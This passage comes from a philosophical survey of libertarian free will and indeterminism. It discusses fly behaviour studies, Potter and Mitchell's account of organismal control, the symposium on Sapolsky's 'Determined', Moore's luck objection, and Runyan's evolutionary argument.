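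They wanted to test what they called the robot hypothesis, that a fly's brain is a deterministic device that turns input into output, with some noise added. If noise caused the turns, the intervals between them should have looked like the intervals between clicks from a Geiger counter. Instead, long intervals were too common, and chance would produce differences this large between the groups and a simulated random process less than once in a thousand experiments. A random process whose rate also varies at random can produce many long intervals, so the researchers next shuffled each fly's intervals into a new order. The shuffled series rarely had the same structure as the original, so the order mattered and each turn depended partly on earlier ones. Nonlinear models, in which small causes can have disproportionate effects, forecast the turns better than linear models, though no forecast was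 very good.

These results support the idea that flies generate variety in their behaviour themselves. In *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* (2010), Björn Brembs, one of the researchers, adds evidence from flies that turn their heads to follow a moving pattern. The neurons that detect the motion vary too little to explain the variation in the head movements, so the central brain presumably adds the rest. But the results are not evidence of indeterminism. Maye and colleagues say that deterministic processes may produce the behaviour they call indeterministic, and a deterministic chaotic system could produce an orderly, nonlinear series of turns. *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results*, a 2023 reanalysis of the same data, also found little randomness in how the flies behaved without stimuli.

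Moore quotes Mele as saying that fruit flies lack free will even if indeterministic brain processes produce some of their behaviour. Mele has also said that if tiny brains are indeterministic, big ones might be too. These remarks are consistent because a fly that could have turned right instead of left has an open alternative but does not consider whether it ought to turn. Moore gives a human example, a sleeping woman whose arm twitches because of an undetermined event in her brain.

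### Resolving what physics leaves open

Potter and Mitchell think the usual question about freedom is backwards. In their view, if the future is always open, freedom in the sense of having alternatives comes automatically, and we should ask how an agent gets any control. Their paper *Chance, Choice, and Control* defends libertarian free will on this basis. They argue that most luck arguments assume a mistaken model of how undetermined decisions occur. An earlier version of the paper is a chapter of Potter's doctoral thesis, *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency* (2025).

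On their account, the laws that govern particles leave many outcomes open, and an organism's organisation limits which of them happen. As Alice hesitates, her molecules could move in countless ways, most of which would produce spasms or nonsense. Her nervous system prevents these, so that what she does fits her goals. She exercises this control over time, forming the values and habits that guide her over the years, then weighing her reasons during a decision and acting on the result. The whole organism does this without having to direct each molecule. So her choice is "under-determined" by the low-level details and still under her control.

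The account explains well why noise in the brain does not turn our behaviour into chaos. It is less clear how it helps with a choice like Alice's. Her organisation rules out spasms, but it allows both lying and telling the truth. If her overall state settles which she does, her choice is determined after all, though by something larger than her molecules. If it does not, she would sometimes lie and sometimes tell the truth in replays with exactly the same organisation, and we still need to know what controls the difference. Potter's thesis answers five versions of the luck argument, including Pereboom's disappearing agent objection. But whatever limits Alice's options may not also select between the remaining ones.

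Tom Clark makes a related argument in *The Disutility of Indeterminism* (2025). He agrees that organisms have real causal powers, but notes that on Potter and Mitchell's own account, control appears only when something limits the indeterminism. He concludes that indeterminism cannot make a choice more up to the agent or give her a kind of responsibility that determinism would rule out. He also asks why anyone would want the power to act against what her own character, desires and deliberation had settled.

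Clark assumes that controlling a choice means necessitating it, which Anscombe gave libertarians a reason to deny. Clark's main point does not need that assumption. If control means preventing unwanted possibilities from happening, a person in a deterministic world could have full control.

Potter and Mitchell would answer that she could not, because if the laws for particles settled everything, her organisation would make no difference to what happens. They need "causal slack" at the level of particles to make room for control at higher levels. But organisation seems to matter in deterministic systems too. How a thermostat is wired explains why a room stays warm, even if every electron in the thermostat obeys deterministic laws. And if the organisation makes some outcomes more frequent than the physical chances would, it becomes an extra influence of the kind Goff accepts. Potter and colleagues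 say that organisation adds constraints without changing the underlying laws, but the complete physical state includes how the parts are arranged, so it may already fix the chances.

### The dispute over *Determined*

The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky argues in *Determined* (2023) that genes, upbringing, hormones and circumstances leave no room for free will. Unlike most determinists, he accepts that quantum events are undetermined, but he holds that their effects cancel out long before they could influence behaviour. In 2025 the journal *Teorema* published a symposium on his book.

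Mitchell (2025), in *Undetermined*, replies that this position leaves more room for agency than it seems to. If neurons are noisy but behaviour is still fixed, something at a higher level must be keeping behaviour on course, and Sapolsky agrees that beliefs and desires do this. On such a view, Mitchell remarks, "we have so much control that we end up with no choice". He argues that beliefs and desires could not fix everything in advance. A country's constitution, laws and precedents do not yield the right sentence for every criminal, which is why it needs judges. People also meet new situations, and nobody could have stored in advance how much each consideration should count in every possible combination. They have to work it out at the time, as Lemos says Jane does with her holiday.

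Mitchell is right that we use judgment to make decisions instead of looking them up in a table, but this does not show that our judgments are undetermined. A deterministic process can also work things out at the time. For example, a chess program evaluates positions that nobody has ever seen, and on the same machine in the same state it will reach the same evaluation.

Sapolsky also holds that we are not responsible for our choices because we never chose what made us who we are. Mitchell calls this circular, since it assumes that we had no freedom at any earlier moment. He rightly points out that people deliberately learn self-control and think about what motives they should have. This answers the view that character simply happens to us, but it does not show that the earliest steps in forming our character were up to us. Mele's account of children had the same difficulty.

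In his contribution to the symposium, Balaguer calls a person "Sapolsky-free" if, in some of her decisions, nothing in the history of the universe had any causal influence on which option she chose. Sapolsky shows that nobody is free in this sense, but Balaguer doubts that anyone worth listening to ever thought otherwise, or would want to make decisions uninfluenced by what she has learned. Libertarians need a choice that the past did not settle, but the past can still have influenced that choice.

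Balaguer also rejects the claim that quantum events always cancel out at larger scales. If some quantum events are undetermined, so are the visible readings of the instruments that measure them, which refutes the general claim. In the brain, the release of chemicals between neurons and the opening of channels in their membranes are good candidates for undetermined events. Sapolsky could still be right that such events do not affect decisions, because a laboratory instrument is built to magnify a quantum event and a brain may not be. Balaguer does not need to deny this, since he holds only that the question is open. He is more cautious than Mitchell, who says that determinism does not hold at any level.

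### If physical chance does all the work

Undetermined events at the right place and time in the brain would threaten free will instead of securing it if Moore is right that nobody controls such events, and so nobody controls what they cause. His argument rests on a principle that many scientists and philosophers accept, that physical causes completely account for physical effects, including the chances of those effects. If the state of the calcium channels fully accounts for the chance that a neuron will release its chemical, Alice's reasons seem to have no further influence on that chance.

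One answer is that Alice's reasons are themselves physical states of her brain, so they would be among the physical causes and would not need to add anything. Balaguer takes this view of decisions. It weakens Moore's claim that Alice has no control over those causes, because the causes would no longer be something separate from her that acts on her. Moore examines the accounts of Balaguer, Franklin and Kane and finds that none clearly escapes his argument, though he thinks one reading of Kane is promising. Lemos defended Kane by saying that an agent controls what her brain does if it meets the ordinary compatibilist standards for control. In *Lemos on the Physical Indeterminism Luck Objection*, Moore replies that these standards do not solve the problem, and appeals to a leading argument against compatibilism.

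Identifying reasons with brain states does seem to answer the worry that physics leaves the mind no role, but it does not explain how Alice controls which way the undetermined events go. Her reasons for honesty and for lying are both in her brain beforehand, whichever prevail.

Runyan rejects the principle that physical causes fully account for physical effects. He argues that when a science's best models give only probabilities, the events are undetermined, the models omit a cause, or both. Models of the nervous system give only probabilities, and they do not include what the conscious animal does as a separate cause. So he thinks that the person may be the missing cause, and that we have no evidence that physical events alone determine the probabilities of all physical events.

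He is right that imperfect models cannot prove the principle. But they are not evidence that the person is a separate cause unless we can rule out ordinary explanations for their errors, such as neurons that nobody recorded. We would need to find that what a person does still helps to predict changes in her brain after we account for everything else in it, and no experiment has come close to testing this.

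Runyan (2026), in *A naturalistic argument against libertarian free will scepticism*, argues from evolution instead. Sceptics have said that natural selection would not favour a kind of agency that determinism rules out, because it would bring no advantage. Runyan answers that creatures like us would benefit from settling matters that are not already settled, in just those cases where our actions help to predict and explain events in a way that nothing else does. He takes this to be a good naturalistic reason for thinking that we sometimes have this power, and he supports it with neuroscientific work on decision-making.

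A hare that turns unpredictably is harder to catch, but it escapes equally often whether its turns are undetermined or come from a deterministic process too complicated for the fox to follow. Similarly, if two creatures weigh their reasons equally well and do equally well as a result, natural selection cannot favour one for making undetermined choices. Runyan therefore needs the undetermined creature to do better than any deterministic one could. That might be so if people contribute something to their decisions that no state of the brain supplies, but the evolutionary argument cannot establish that they do, because the supposed advantage depends on that contribution.
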